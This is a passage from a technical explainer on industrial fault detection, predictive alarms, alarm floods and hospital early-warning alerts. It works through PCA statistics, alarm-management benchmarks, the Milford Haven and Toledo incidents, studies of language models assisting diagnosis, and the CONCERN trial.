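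Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for finding such cases among hundreds of instruments. It replaces the original readings with new combinations of them, called components, that do not correlate with each other. With two standardised temperatures, x₁ and x₂, the components are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2 to keep the scale the same:

t₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with a normal variance λ₁ = 1 + 0.95 = 1.95

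t₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with a normal variance λ₂ = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

Hotelling's T² then measures how far the plant is from its normal state. It squares each component, divides it by its normal variance, and adds up the results for the k components in use:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

For readings of +1.5 and −1.5, t₁ is 0 and t₂² is 4.5, so T² = 0/1.95 + 4.5/0.05 = 90. In normal operation, 99% of T² values fall below about 9.2. If both thermometers read +1.5, T² would be only 4.5/1.95, or 2.3, because the two temperatures often rise together.

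A real plant has many instruments that move almost in step, and this creates a difficulty that SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure* describes. Some of the components have almost no variance, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies trivial noise. Engineers therefore use only the first few components for T². They cover what is left with a second measure, the squared prediction error (SPE). The software rebuilds each reading from the components it kept, and adds up the squares of the differences e between the p actual readings and the rebuilt ones:

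SPE = e₁² + e₂² + … + eₚ²

The second measure, the SPE, is needed because T² can miss a fault. If the software had kept only the first component in the example, T² would have been 0. The rebuilt readings would both have been 0, so the SPE would have been 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, far above its 99% limit of about 0.33. T² rises when the plant moves unusually far in a familiar direction, such as when all the temperatures climb together, while the SPE rises when readings that normally move together stop doing so.

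A 99% limit can still produce many false alarms. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) calculates that a detector checking the plant every 30 seconds makes about 2,880 decisions a day. If 1% of its decisions in normal operation are wrong, it produces about 29 false alarms a day. Reducing that to three a day requires an error rate of 0.1%.

### Comparing detectors on a simulated plant

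Real plants seldom record exactly when each fault began and what it was. Researchers therefore test most detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, Downs and Vogel's 1993 computer model of a real chemical plant. It has about 50 variables and 20 faults that a researcher can switch on.

Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) tried five detectors on it in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. One was a set of ±3 limits on each variable, and another a version of PCA. A third, which they call ensemble learning, predicts every variable from all the others and gives a warning when the combined error is too large. This amounts to a soft sensor for every instrument. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications for four of the faults.

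| Fault | ±3 limits | PCA | LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one feed | 87.1 | 85.6 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Condenser cooling-water temperature | 41.0 | 16.4 | 28.6 | 99.7 |
| Temperature of another feed | 49.3 | 19.1 | 20.7 | 66.1 |
| Unknown cause (fault 19) | 42.3 | 8.9 | 22.8 | 69.4 |

The ensemble did best on most faults, but it scored below 70% on five of the 17 that the paper lists. The list omits faults 3, 9 and 15, which other researchers have long found almost impossible to detect.

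Surprisingly, the simple limits beat PCA on all 17 faults, but this is probably due more to the test than to PCA. If the 53 variables were independent, each with ±3 limits, at least one would cross its limits in about 13% of normal moments. These false alarms barely lower the accuracy figure if the plant is faulty for most of the test, and the paper omits the curves that would show them separately.

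*Process monitoring using PCA* explains that engineers distinguish detecting a fault from identifying the variables involved and from diagnosing the cause. To help operators with the second step, software can show how much each variable contributed to the warning. When Ammar Khodja and colleagues changed the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, the largest contribution came from the water's flow, probably because the control system had already adjusted the flow to keep the reactor temperature steady. Automatic control can hide a fault in this way, and the first visible sign may be a valve compensating more than usual.

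To diagnose faults, the researchers trained classifiers on labelled examples of all 20 faults. The best classifier was right 99% of the time, but it could only choose from the faults in its training data. Ammar Khodja and colleagues note that the pilot plants they hope to monitor typically have no such labels. Staff there also change the operating conditions on purpose, so what counts as normal keeps changing.

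### Forecasting an alarm

The methods so far detect a problem that already exists. A predictive alarm estimates when a reading will cross its limit. In the simplest version, the software divides the remaining distance by the current rate of change:

time to alarm = (limit − reading) / rate of change

If the level in a column is 62%, the alarm limit is 80% and the level is rising by 0.3 percentage points a minute, the alarm is 60 minutes away. The weak point of this forecast is the rate, because if noise makes it look like 0.6 points a minute, the forecast drops to 30 minutes. The forecast also assumes that nothing else changes, although a controller may open a valve and stop the rise. Learned models are meant to improve on this by using other readings and the patterns that preceded past alarms.

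One commercial example is Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, which went on sale in March 2026 and runs on top of one of the company's distributed control systems. Honeywell (2026) says that in pilots with customers including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have occurred.

The most detailed accounts come from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, which tried the assistant on its delayed coker. This unit heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter oils and solid coke. A steam turbine drives one of the unit's compressors. When power fluctuations upset the boilers, steam pressure can drop and trip the compressor, which shuts the unit down and forces the refinery to burn off gas. A few minutes' notice lets operators cut the steam to less important equipment and keep the compressor running.

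By November 2025 the assistant had warned of five pressure dips, an average of 12 minutes ahead, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025). The refinery had aimed for 10 to 15 minutes, though its engineers thought 15 to 25 would be more useful. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) adds that the model improved after engineers gave it the rate of change, acceleration, volatility and distance to the threshold. These are the quantities in the simple formula plus two others. Operators had acted on at least two of the assistant's warnings.

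Neither these articles nor Honeywell's announcement gives the number of false alarms, which is needed to calculate the positive predictive value, or the number of pressure dips that came without a warning, which is needed to calculate the sensitivity. The five dips could be all that occurred or a small share. The 2026 article also says that accuracy "increased by 85%" without giving a starting point, so the figure is ambiguous.

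Even with full records, the warnings would be hard to check for accuracy, for the same reason as in hospitals. If operators cut steam use after a warning and the pressure holds, no one can tell from the log whether it would have dropped otherwise.

The pilot also shows that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. A model that predicted when the coke drums would fill reached 75% accuracy, but the refinery dropped it because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions outside the model. Another model predicted when the heater tubes would need spalling, in which steam blasts the coke out of them. It also reached about 75%, and the engineers saw strong potential in it because it helped them plan work needed every 28 to 30 days. Evidence builds up slowly at that interval, and by November 2025 the refinery had tested the spalling model on one event.

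### Software that suggests the cause and the response

The Port Arthur pilot included alarm guidance, which shows the operator what happened when an alarm sounded in the past and which response worked best. TotalEnergies' own specialists approved the advice for more than 300 measurement points on the coker. Staff at the refinery thought the guidance was most valuable for new operators, who have not seen many of the situations.

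Chevron found that advice of this kind is hard to extract from old records. It had five to ten years of records of alarms, operator actions and outcomes, but an action that follows an alarm may be a response to something elsewhere in the plant. Machine learning on these records alone produced many false connections. In Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge*, the company's engineer called them hallucinations. Chevron and Honeywell then added a map of how the equipment, controls and safety systems connect. A person still approves each recommendation before it appears on the operator's screen.

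General-purpose language models could do more of this work by combining alarms, manuals, maintenance notes and the output of a diagnostic tool. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested whether that improves the diagnosis. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, read numerical summaries of 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs and classified each run as normal or as one of five faults. The models then repeated the task with the answer from a specialist tool, a conventional statistical classifier.

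The language models alone were right in 65% of cases on average. When given the tool's answer, they were right in 77%, which was worse than the tool alone at 83%. At least one of the two was right in 93% of cases, so there was room for improvement.

The main problem was that the language models ignored correct answers from the tool. In 295 cases the tool was right and the language model's first answer was wrong, and the model still answered wrongly in 140 of them. The models made the opposite error, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, in 15 of 99 cases. Telling the models to weigh both sources and defer to neither lowered accuracy slightly, to 76%. Also reminding them of their first answer lowered it to 72%.

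Kim chose a tool that made enough mistakes to test the combination, so the gap could be different with another tool. More reasoning effort made four of the models better at diagnosing on their own, but did not clearly close the gap. For a plant that already has a reliable diagnostic tool, the relevant comparison is between the tool alone and the tool with a language model added, so it is not enough for a supplier to show that the tool improves the language model.

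Checking the advice with another language model can also make results worse. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) had language models respond to 20 fault scenarios in a simulated plant. With the smallest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when nothing checked its proposals, in 15 when a language model judged them, and in 7 when fixed rules determined which actions were permissible. These models acted on the plant directly. Honeywell intends its next product to do the same, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Where an operator makes the decision, checking the advice is part of the operator's job. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested how people work with such advice in a simulated control room.

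## Thresholds, false alarms and the limits of attention

Hospital scoring systems and plant detectors both issue a warning when their output crosses a threshold, and a person has to deal with each warning. The share of warnings that are false depends on both the system's accuracy and how rare the event is.

### Why an accurate model can give mostly false warnings

Suppose a ward model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of patients will deteriorate in the next day. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

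| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model catches 16 of the 20 patients who deteriorate. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people, so only 16 of its 114 alerts are right, or 14%. If the event is ten times rarer, at 0.2%, the same model needs 10,000 patients to find 16 true cases, and it gives 998 false alerts along the way. Fewer than 2% of its alerts are then right. The general formula is:

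positive predictive value = (sensitivity × event rate) / [sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

For half the alerts to be right at an event rate of 2%, the model could flag only 16 of the 980 stable patients, which requires a specificity of 98.4%.

A false alert in this sense may still be useful. A flagged patient's risk is 14%, seven times the average, which a nurse may be glad to know. But six times out of seven, the nurse will find nothing that needs urgent treatment.

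The same calculation applies to plants, where events are rarer and checks are more frequent. A 1% error rate can mean 29 false alarms a day, so if a real fault occurs once a month, the operator gets more than 800 false alarms for each real one.

Medication alerts appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that the software flags as risky. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* covers a system that produced 39,286 alerts on 374,133 orders in less than a year. The researchers checked 382 of these alerts against the patients' records and judged 28, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so the share among all alerts may be higher.

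### Where to set the threshold

A hospital that accepts some false alerts still has to decide how many. The standard answer in decision theory compares the expected cost of warning with the expected cost of staying silent. Let p be the patient's probability of deteriorating, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed event. A warning is unnecessary with probability 1 − p, and silence is a mistake with probability p. Warning is therefore the cheaper choice when:

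(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

Adding p × C_F to both sides gives C_F < p × (C_F + C_M), so the rule is:

warn when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed event is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. At exactly that risk, the hospital accepts 20 false alarms for each real one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The rule requires a true probability, which many products do not provide. For instance, someone who read the Epic Deterioration Index as a percentage would set the threshold far too high.

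C_M should also include only the harm that a warning would prevent. If treatment prevents half the harm, a miss counts as 10 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9%. If the doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered antibiotics, the warning prevents nothing, so C_M is zero and no level of risk justifies an alert.

In a plant, the rule justifies nearly any alarm an engineer can think of. If an explosion would cost 10,000 times as much as an operator's time to check a reading, the threshold for an alarm is about a 0.01% chance of an explosion. Engineers can apply the rule correctly to each alarm and still build a system that no operator can use, because they are judging each alarm as if it were the only one.

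### What one false alarm does to the next

People respond less readily to warnings after a run of false ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped answering his calls. Because of this effect, every false alarm does further harm that the simple rule leaves out.

A false alarm can do more harm by making staff less responsive to later warnings than it does directly. Suppose the direct harm of a false alarm is 1 and the harm of a missed event is 20, and that each false alarm makes staff one percentage point less likely to respond to each of the next ten real warnings. The expected harm from those missed responses is 10 × 0.01 × 20 = 2, twice the direct harm. The total is then 3, which raises the alarm threshold from 1/21, or about 5%, to 3/23, or about 13%. The one-point drop is an invented figure, and a hospital would have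 to measure its own.

A less sensitive system can therefore help more patients. In the example above, the model caught 16 of 20 deteriorations with 98 false alerts. If staff respond to half of its alerts, they reach 8 of those patients in time. A stricter threshold might catch 12 with 28 false alerts, but if staff respond to 80% of all its alerts, they reach 9 or 10 patients in time.

Operators may fail to respond to alarms because they doubt them, but even an operator who believes every alarm may not have time to deal with them all. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a group set up by Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes both problems. Too many alarms while the plant is stable lead operators to doubt and habitually ignore them. During an upset, operators who receive too many alarms abandon them and look for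 the cause by other means. This is the judgement of experienced engineers rather than an experimental result, but it implies that more accurate alarms would solve only part of the problem.

People also respond to the absence of a warning. Human-factors researchers call it compliance when people act on an alarm, and reliance when they assume all is well because no alarm has sounded. False alarms mainly weaken compliance. Missed events should weaken reliance, but they are hard to notice. In the table above, 882 of the 886 patients without an alert did not deteriorate, so a nurse could rely on the absence of alerts for months without encountering a miss, even though the system missed a fifth of all deteriorations.

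Raising the threshold gives staff fewer false alerts and more reason to act on each one, but it also makes the absence of an alert a less reliable sign that nothing is wrong. If staff check their patients less because the system now seems better, a form of automation bias, they may lose some of the benefit of the higher threshold.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. By the end of the morning, the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was the only unit it fed that was still running.

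Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into one of the cracker's vessels, although its outlet valve was closed. The control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the line to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and an outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source roughly 110 metres away and exploded. The last fires went out on Tuesday evening.

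The explosion happened about five hours after the storm first upset the plant, so the staff had time to find the fault, but during those hours they faced what the HSE calls a barrage of alarms. Its investigators concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that the control screens gave no proper overview of the process. If operators had compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out, they would probably have seen that liquid was building up, but neither the alarms nor the screens made that comparison easy.

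Besides the problems with the alarms, the HSE found poor maintenance of equipment and instruments, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

### How plants limit the number of alarms

In 1999, EEMUA published its guide to alarm systems, usually called EEMUA 191. ISA followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2, which it revised in 2016. Both define an alarm narrowly. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) quotes ISA's definition, which covers an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A message that a batch has finished is useful but is not an alarm. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of the guide, has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts. An alert in this sense ranks below an alarm, which can confuse readers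 used to hospital alerts.

Engineers apply the definition through a process called rationalisation. Drawing on operators' experience, a team reviews the possible alarms, decides which to keep and records the reason for each. The team should include people from several disciplines. This takes a lot of work at an existing plant with thousands of alarms, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that a site with only moderate problems can start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat most often without need. This can bring a quick improvement. In many control systems, according to VanCamp, as few as ten sources out of thousands produce about 80% of all alarms.

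Rationalisation also removes duplicates. When a pump stops unexpectedly, the operator may get one alarm for the pump, another for low flow and a third for low pressure. All three are true, but the operator needs only one. A team can test its proposed changes by applying them to the past month's alarm log and counting how many alarms remain.

Each remaining alarm gets a priority based on how serious the consequences of inaction would be and how long the operator has to act. The usual aim is for about 80% of the alarms that sound to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most are high priority, the label no longer helps an operator decide what to do first.

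The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance combines benchmark figures from ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 with its own grading. They apply to a single operator's console.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a day or more | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
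| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | Under 1% | Over 5% |

The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, act and see the reading start to recover. An alarm flood begins when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes, which leaves less than a minute for each. By EEMUA's definition, it ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes.

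These EEMUA figures come from the third edition (2013). The fourth edition appeared in December 2024. According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), the main changes are a new structure, terms that match the latest standards and a section on remote sites.

The benchmarks are precise, but the evidence for them is limited. VanCamp, who works for the control-system maker Emerson and sits on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies involved and that validating them requires more research on operators. A plant can also meet the benchmarks while having alarms that nobody understands.

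Averages can also hide the worst periods. In VanCamp's example, the average was 16.5 alarms an hour, somewhat above the target of 12 but below the level at which the site would have to act. The rate was 100.7 an hour during alarm floods and 7.9 the rest of the time.

### The flood at Toledo

On 20 September 2022, liquid naphtha, a flammable product of crude oil, overflowed from a tower at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, into a drum meant for fuel gas. Two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, were draining the drum when the vapour ignited and killed them. In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, counted 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before and just after the fire, at a console that normally had one operator.

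The day before the fire, the console averaged 9.5 alarms an hour and spent 0.69% of its ten-minute periods above the flood limit, which met the 1% target. On the day of the fire, it averaged 254.5 alarms an hour and spent 69% of the periods above the limit. The CSB points out that 1% of a month is about seven hours. A plant can therefore meet the monthly target even if one operator spends almost a whole shift in an alarm flood.

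In the last 75 minutes before the fire, alarms sounded 765 times at the console, and six alarms accounted for nearly half of the total. The most frequent sounded 22 times in one minute. It signalled a high flow from the gas plant to the drum, which was a clue to where the liquid was coming from. The investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The operators did not close the valve feeding the overflow until nearly 20 minutes after the fire began.

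This alarm was the worst nuisance on the console by the usual measures, but it was also one of the most useful, and removing it would have deprived the operators of the clue. A deadband, or a delay before the alarm could clear and sound again, might have turned the 22 repetitions into one alarm that stayed on the screen. The CSB concluded that fuller use of these methods would have made the flood of alarms more manageable, and that the operators could then have prevented or stopped the flow.

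The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods to its standard, including a limit on the peak alarm rate. ISA had already begun work on a new edition. According to the CSB, the Toledo refinery's new owner now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly and follows up whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

For the period after an upset, EEMUA's guidance describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as likely to make the operator stop using the alarm system. The Toledo console reached 281 alarms in ten minutes.

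### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff use the term alert fatigue for the loss of attention that comes from too many alerts. Most of the evidence concerns medication alerts, because the software records whether the doctor changes the order or overrides the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals. Across inpatients and outpatients, staff overrode 95% of all alerts, and for 37.7% they recorded no reason.

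These figures apply less to deterioration warnings than people sometimes assume. A medication alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe, whereas a deterioration alert prompts someone to look at a patient. A nurse can also acknowledge a deterioration alert and do nothing, which would not be recorded as an override.

*Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (2025) describes a randomised trial that tested whether sepsis alerts could be used to teach nurses about sepsis. A large American health system put a link to a short lesson in a sepsis alert in its records system. The researchers introduced the link to groups of nursing units one after another in random order, so that they could compare units with and without it. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but staff viewed the lesson only 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

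Almost nobody followed the link, but nurses may still have paid attention to the alerts themselves. A nurse who has just learned that a patient may have sepsis has good reason not to stop for a lesson. The researchers thought the content was useful and blamed the low uptake on delivering it through a disruptive alert.

### When an override is the right decision

Doctors can have a high override rate without being careless. If only 7.3% of alerts are relevant, a doctor who never made a mistake would override almost 93% of them. The rate alone is not enough to tell this doctor from one who dismisses every alert unread, so someone has to check which alerts each of them overrode.

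The studies in Poly and colleagues' review judged whether overrides were appropriate by comparing them with the patients' records and clinical guidelines. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Common reasons for overriding an alert were that the doctor would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, but each study developed its own criteria, which may explain part of the range. For alerts about interactions between two drugs, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

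*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at the doctors and other prescribers most likely to be careless, the 62 with the highest override rates in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight drug-interaction overrides from each prescriber and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, even though the hospitals had already screened out many unimportant alerts. The other 32% put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and other harm. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined whether patients were harmed, and all five reported more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

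Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, go further and argue that developers should treat overrides as training data. Their example is software that recommends a heart failure drug, and they distinguish five reasons why a clinician might reject the advice:

- The clinician knows something that is not in the record, such as that the patient has stopped taking their pills.
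- The clinician has the same information and disagrees, for example because the patient's potassium is too high.
- The clinician agrees but has no time to discuss the drug at this visit.
- Clinic rules require a cardiologist's approval first.
- The clinician has never started a patient on this drug and does not feel confident doing so.

A rejection is direct evidence against a recommendation only when the person rejecting it judged the same information as the software. If 35 of 50 doctors reject a good recommendation because they lack experience, software that learns equally from every rejection will stop making it. An acceptance can be just as uninformative when it comes from someone who accepts nearly everything.

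But clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the reason from patterns. Singh and colleagues have not yet published tests of the method. They also designed it for long-term illnesses, where the same doctor sees the same patients for years and the software can learn how each decision turned out. A night nurse who dismisses a deterioration alert may never see the patient again, which leaves the software much less to learn from.

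### Ways to reduce the load, and their risks

Designers can keep most of a system's sensitivity by grading its warnings. NEWS does this with two thresholds, which reserve the most disruptive response for the patients at highest risk. Some medication systems give their most serious alerts a "hard stop", which blocks the doctor's order. Poly and colleagues cite evidence that hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides, but advise hospitals to use them carefully. A mistaken hard stop can delay a treatment the patient needs.

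People also tend to grade alarms too high. VanCamp describes engineers who set an alarm's priority by assuming that the operator's response fails, then the protective system, then the next human response. Almost any alarm can lead to a disaster under those assumptions, so too many get the highest priority. At the other end of the scale, staff may learn to ignore the lowest-grade alarms, including those for patients who are just starting to get worse.

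Suppression removes warnings that are unlikely to be useful. In a plant, software can silence the low-flow alarm on a pump that operators have shut down on purpose, or replace several related alarms with one. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. At Toledo, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on the tower that was filling with naphtha. The operator knew about the level at the time, but the alarms disappeared from the active list, and the tower later overflowed. Some plants forbid shelving for their most important alarms. Suppression can also improve a plant's alarm figures without fixing anything, since a suppressed alarm no longer counts as one that has been active all day.

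Hospitals can switch off whole categories of alert, but the evidence about which ones to switch off is inconsistent. In their review, Poly and colleagues suggest starting with categories that doctors usually override for good reasons, including drug allergies. In the two Saudi hospitals, however, allergy alerts were among those that staff most often overrode inappropriately. A hospital that relied on the review without checking its own records might turn off the alerts it most needed.

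Plants can reduce repeated alarms with an on-delay, which makes an alarm sound only after the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time. A 60-second delay filters out shorter spikes but also gives the operator 60 seconds less to respond. Losing that minute is harmless when a column takes an hour to fill but dangerous when a compressor can trip in two minutes.

In hospitals, a re-alert delay stops the software from repeating a warning about the same patient for a set period. Without one, a score that updates every 15 minutes could produce 48 alerts for a patient who stays above the threshold for 12 hours. A four-hour delay would cut this to three. But if the patient gets sharply worse an hour after the first alert, the software sends no new alert for another three hours, and staff may take this as a sign that the patient is no worse. Designers can reduce this risk by letting a large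 rise in the score trigger an alert during the delay, though this requires a second threshold, which will produce its own false alarms.

Operators in an alarm flood can also reduce the number of problems they face. The CSB judged that shutting down the Toledo unit, or circulating its contents without processing them, would probably have let the operators cope with the alarms and find the critical valve. It recommended that the refinery make clear to employees that they have the authority to stop unsafe work, and train them to use it during alarm floods. A ward cannot stop caring for its patients, so when nurses get more alerts than they can handle, the closest equivalent is to bring in more staff.

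## Delivering the warning, and whether outcomes improve

A hospital can show a risk score as a coloured dot, which staff may miss, or page it to a critical-care doctor. The choice determines who learns of the danger, how soon, and how much work each warning creates.

### Who gets the warning, and in what form

A ward nurse can check a patient within minutes but usually can't prescribe treatment, while a doctor who can prescribe may be busy with other patients. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI systems in live use and found that designers had chosen very different recipients for the warnings. The table shows five arrangements, two of them from the review (COMPOSER and Kaiser Permanente). SCREEN uses a simple rule, and the other four use learned models.

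| System | Who gets the warning | Form | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN, four American hospitals | Every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team | Coloured icon on the patient list | No reply needed |
| SCREEN, five Saudi hospitals | Bedside nurse, charge nurse and medical team | Alert in the electronic record | Nurse and doctor acknowledge it |
| COMPOSER, two American emergency departments | Nurse | Alert in the patient's chart | Decides whether to tell a doctor |
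| Kaiser Permanente, 19 hospitals | Nurses at a remote centre | Hourly risk scores | Decide whether to contact the rapid response team |
| RWJBarnabas Health, 11 hospitals | Rapid response team | Automatic notification | Assesses the patient |

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* explains why COMPOSER's alerts went to nurses rather than doctors. An alert appears only when someone opens the patient's chart, and nurses open charts more often than doctors, who may have 15 to 20 patients at once in these emergency departments. The nurses passed about 55% of the alerts on to doctors. The other 45% may have been false alarms that the nurses were right to hold back, or alerts for patients who needed treatment and didn't get it, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

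An alert that interrupts is harder to miss, but it takes attention away from another patient. CONCERN's icon is on the screen staff see when they log in, so it doesn't interrupt anyone, but a nurse busy at a bedside won't see it turn red. A page reaches people wherever they are. Plant alarms nearly always interrupt, because an operator may have only minutes to act.

Staff can respond faster to a warning that comes with a reason. If a score rose because of a low oxygen reading, a nurse can first check whether the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. Double-clicking CONCERN's icon opens a screen with details of the prediction. Many other systems list Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs that produced it. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians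 often found these values unhelpful. A doctor cannot tell from them whether the patient has pneumonia or is bleeding.

Some systems require staff to acknowledge alerts. In the SCREEN trial, both the bedside nurse and the doctor had to acknowledge each one, according to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports that nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them, and doctors for 72%. But only 14% of these patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, so an acknowledgement was poor evidence that anyone had followed the recommended steps. Plants have the same problem. At Texas City, operators had acknowledged the level alarm on the overfilling column.

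Designers also have to plan for warnings that get no response. The software can repeat the warning, pass it to someone more senior after a set delay, or check whether treatment has begun and page the doctor if it hasn't. Each option makes it less likely that a patient is forgotten, but adds to the messages staff receive. In a plant, an automatic trip may shut down equipment if the operator doesn't respond.

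### Why a good warning may save few lives

A warning saves a life only if several things go right in turn. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 ward patients would die without the system. The software warns early enough in 180 of these cases. In half of those, staff already know the patient is in danger, so the warning adds new information in only 90 cases. Staff change the treatment in half of these, or 45, and the new treatment saves one patient in five. This saves 9 lives, reducing deaths by 3%, from 300 to 291.

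All these figures are invented, but none is especially pessimistic. Saving nine lives per 10,000 patients would be well worthwhile, but a simple trial would need more than a million patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SCREEN's researchers planned for 65,250 patients, which they calculated was enough to detect a fall in the death rate of about a fifth, from 3.13% to 2.46%.

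A trial that finds no change in deaths is therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't work. A very large fall in deaths also needs a close look, because warnings would have to succeed at nearly every step to produce it.

### CONCERN: a score built from nurses' charting

The largest reported effect in a randomised trial comes from CONCERN, a Columbia University system that makes its predictions from the way nurses chart. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* gives a change in pallor and a slight change in mental state as examples of what nurses notice before vital signs shift. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check more often and write more notes than the rules require. Other members of the team may not see this pattern in the chart. CONCERN uses gradient-boosted trees to turn it into an hourly rating of low, increased or high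 risk.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) tested CONCERN for a year in each of two health systems in the north-eastern United States. The researchers randomised 74 hospital units, including intensive care units, so that staff saw the icon in 37 units but not in the other 37. The hospitals' rules for responding to a deteriorating patient stayed the same in both groups. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

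| First event recorded | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |

A hazard ratio compares two groups' risk of an event at any given moment, among patients who are still in hospital and have not yet had one. The widely quoted 35.6% reduction in risk comes from the hazard ratio for death, which was 0.644 before rounding. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

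The mean stay was also shorter, at 157.9 hours compared with 172.7. Rossetti and colleagues describe this as an 11.2% reduction, but the two means and the adjusted ratio of 0.914 both correspond to a reduction of about 8.6%.

The main weakness is that the researchers followed each patient only to the first event, so someone who went to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. CONCERN increased transfers, which could have removed some deaths from its total. This seems to be only part of the explanation in the raw counts, where there were about 40 fewer deaths and about 18 more transfers with CONCERN for every 10,000 stays. Even if every extra transfer had ended in death, transfers would account for less than half the gap. However, the increase in transfers is larger after adjustment. A comparison of all deaths, regardless of which event came first, would be easier to interpret.

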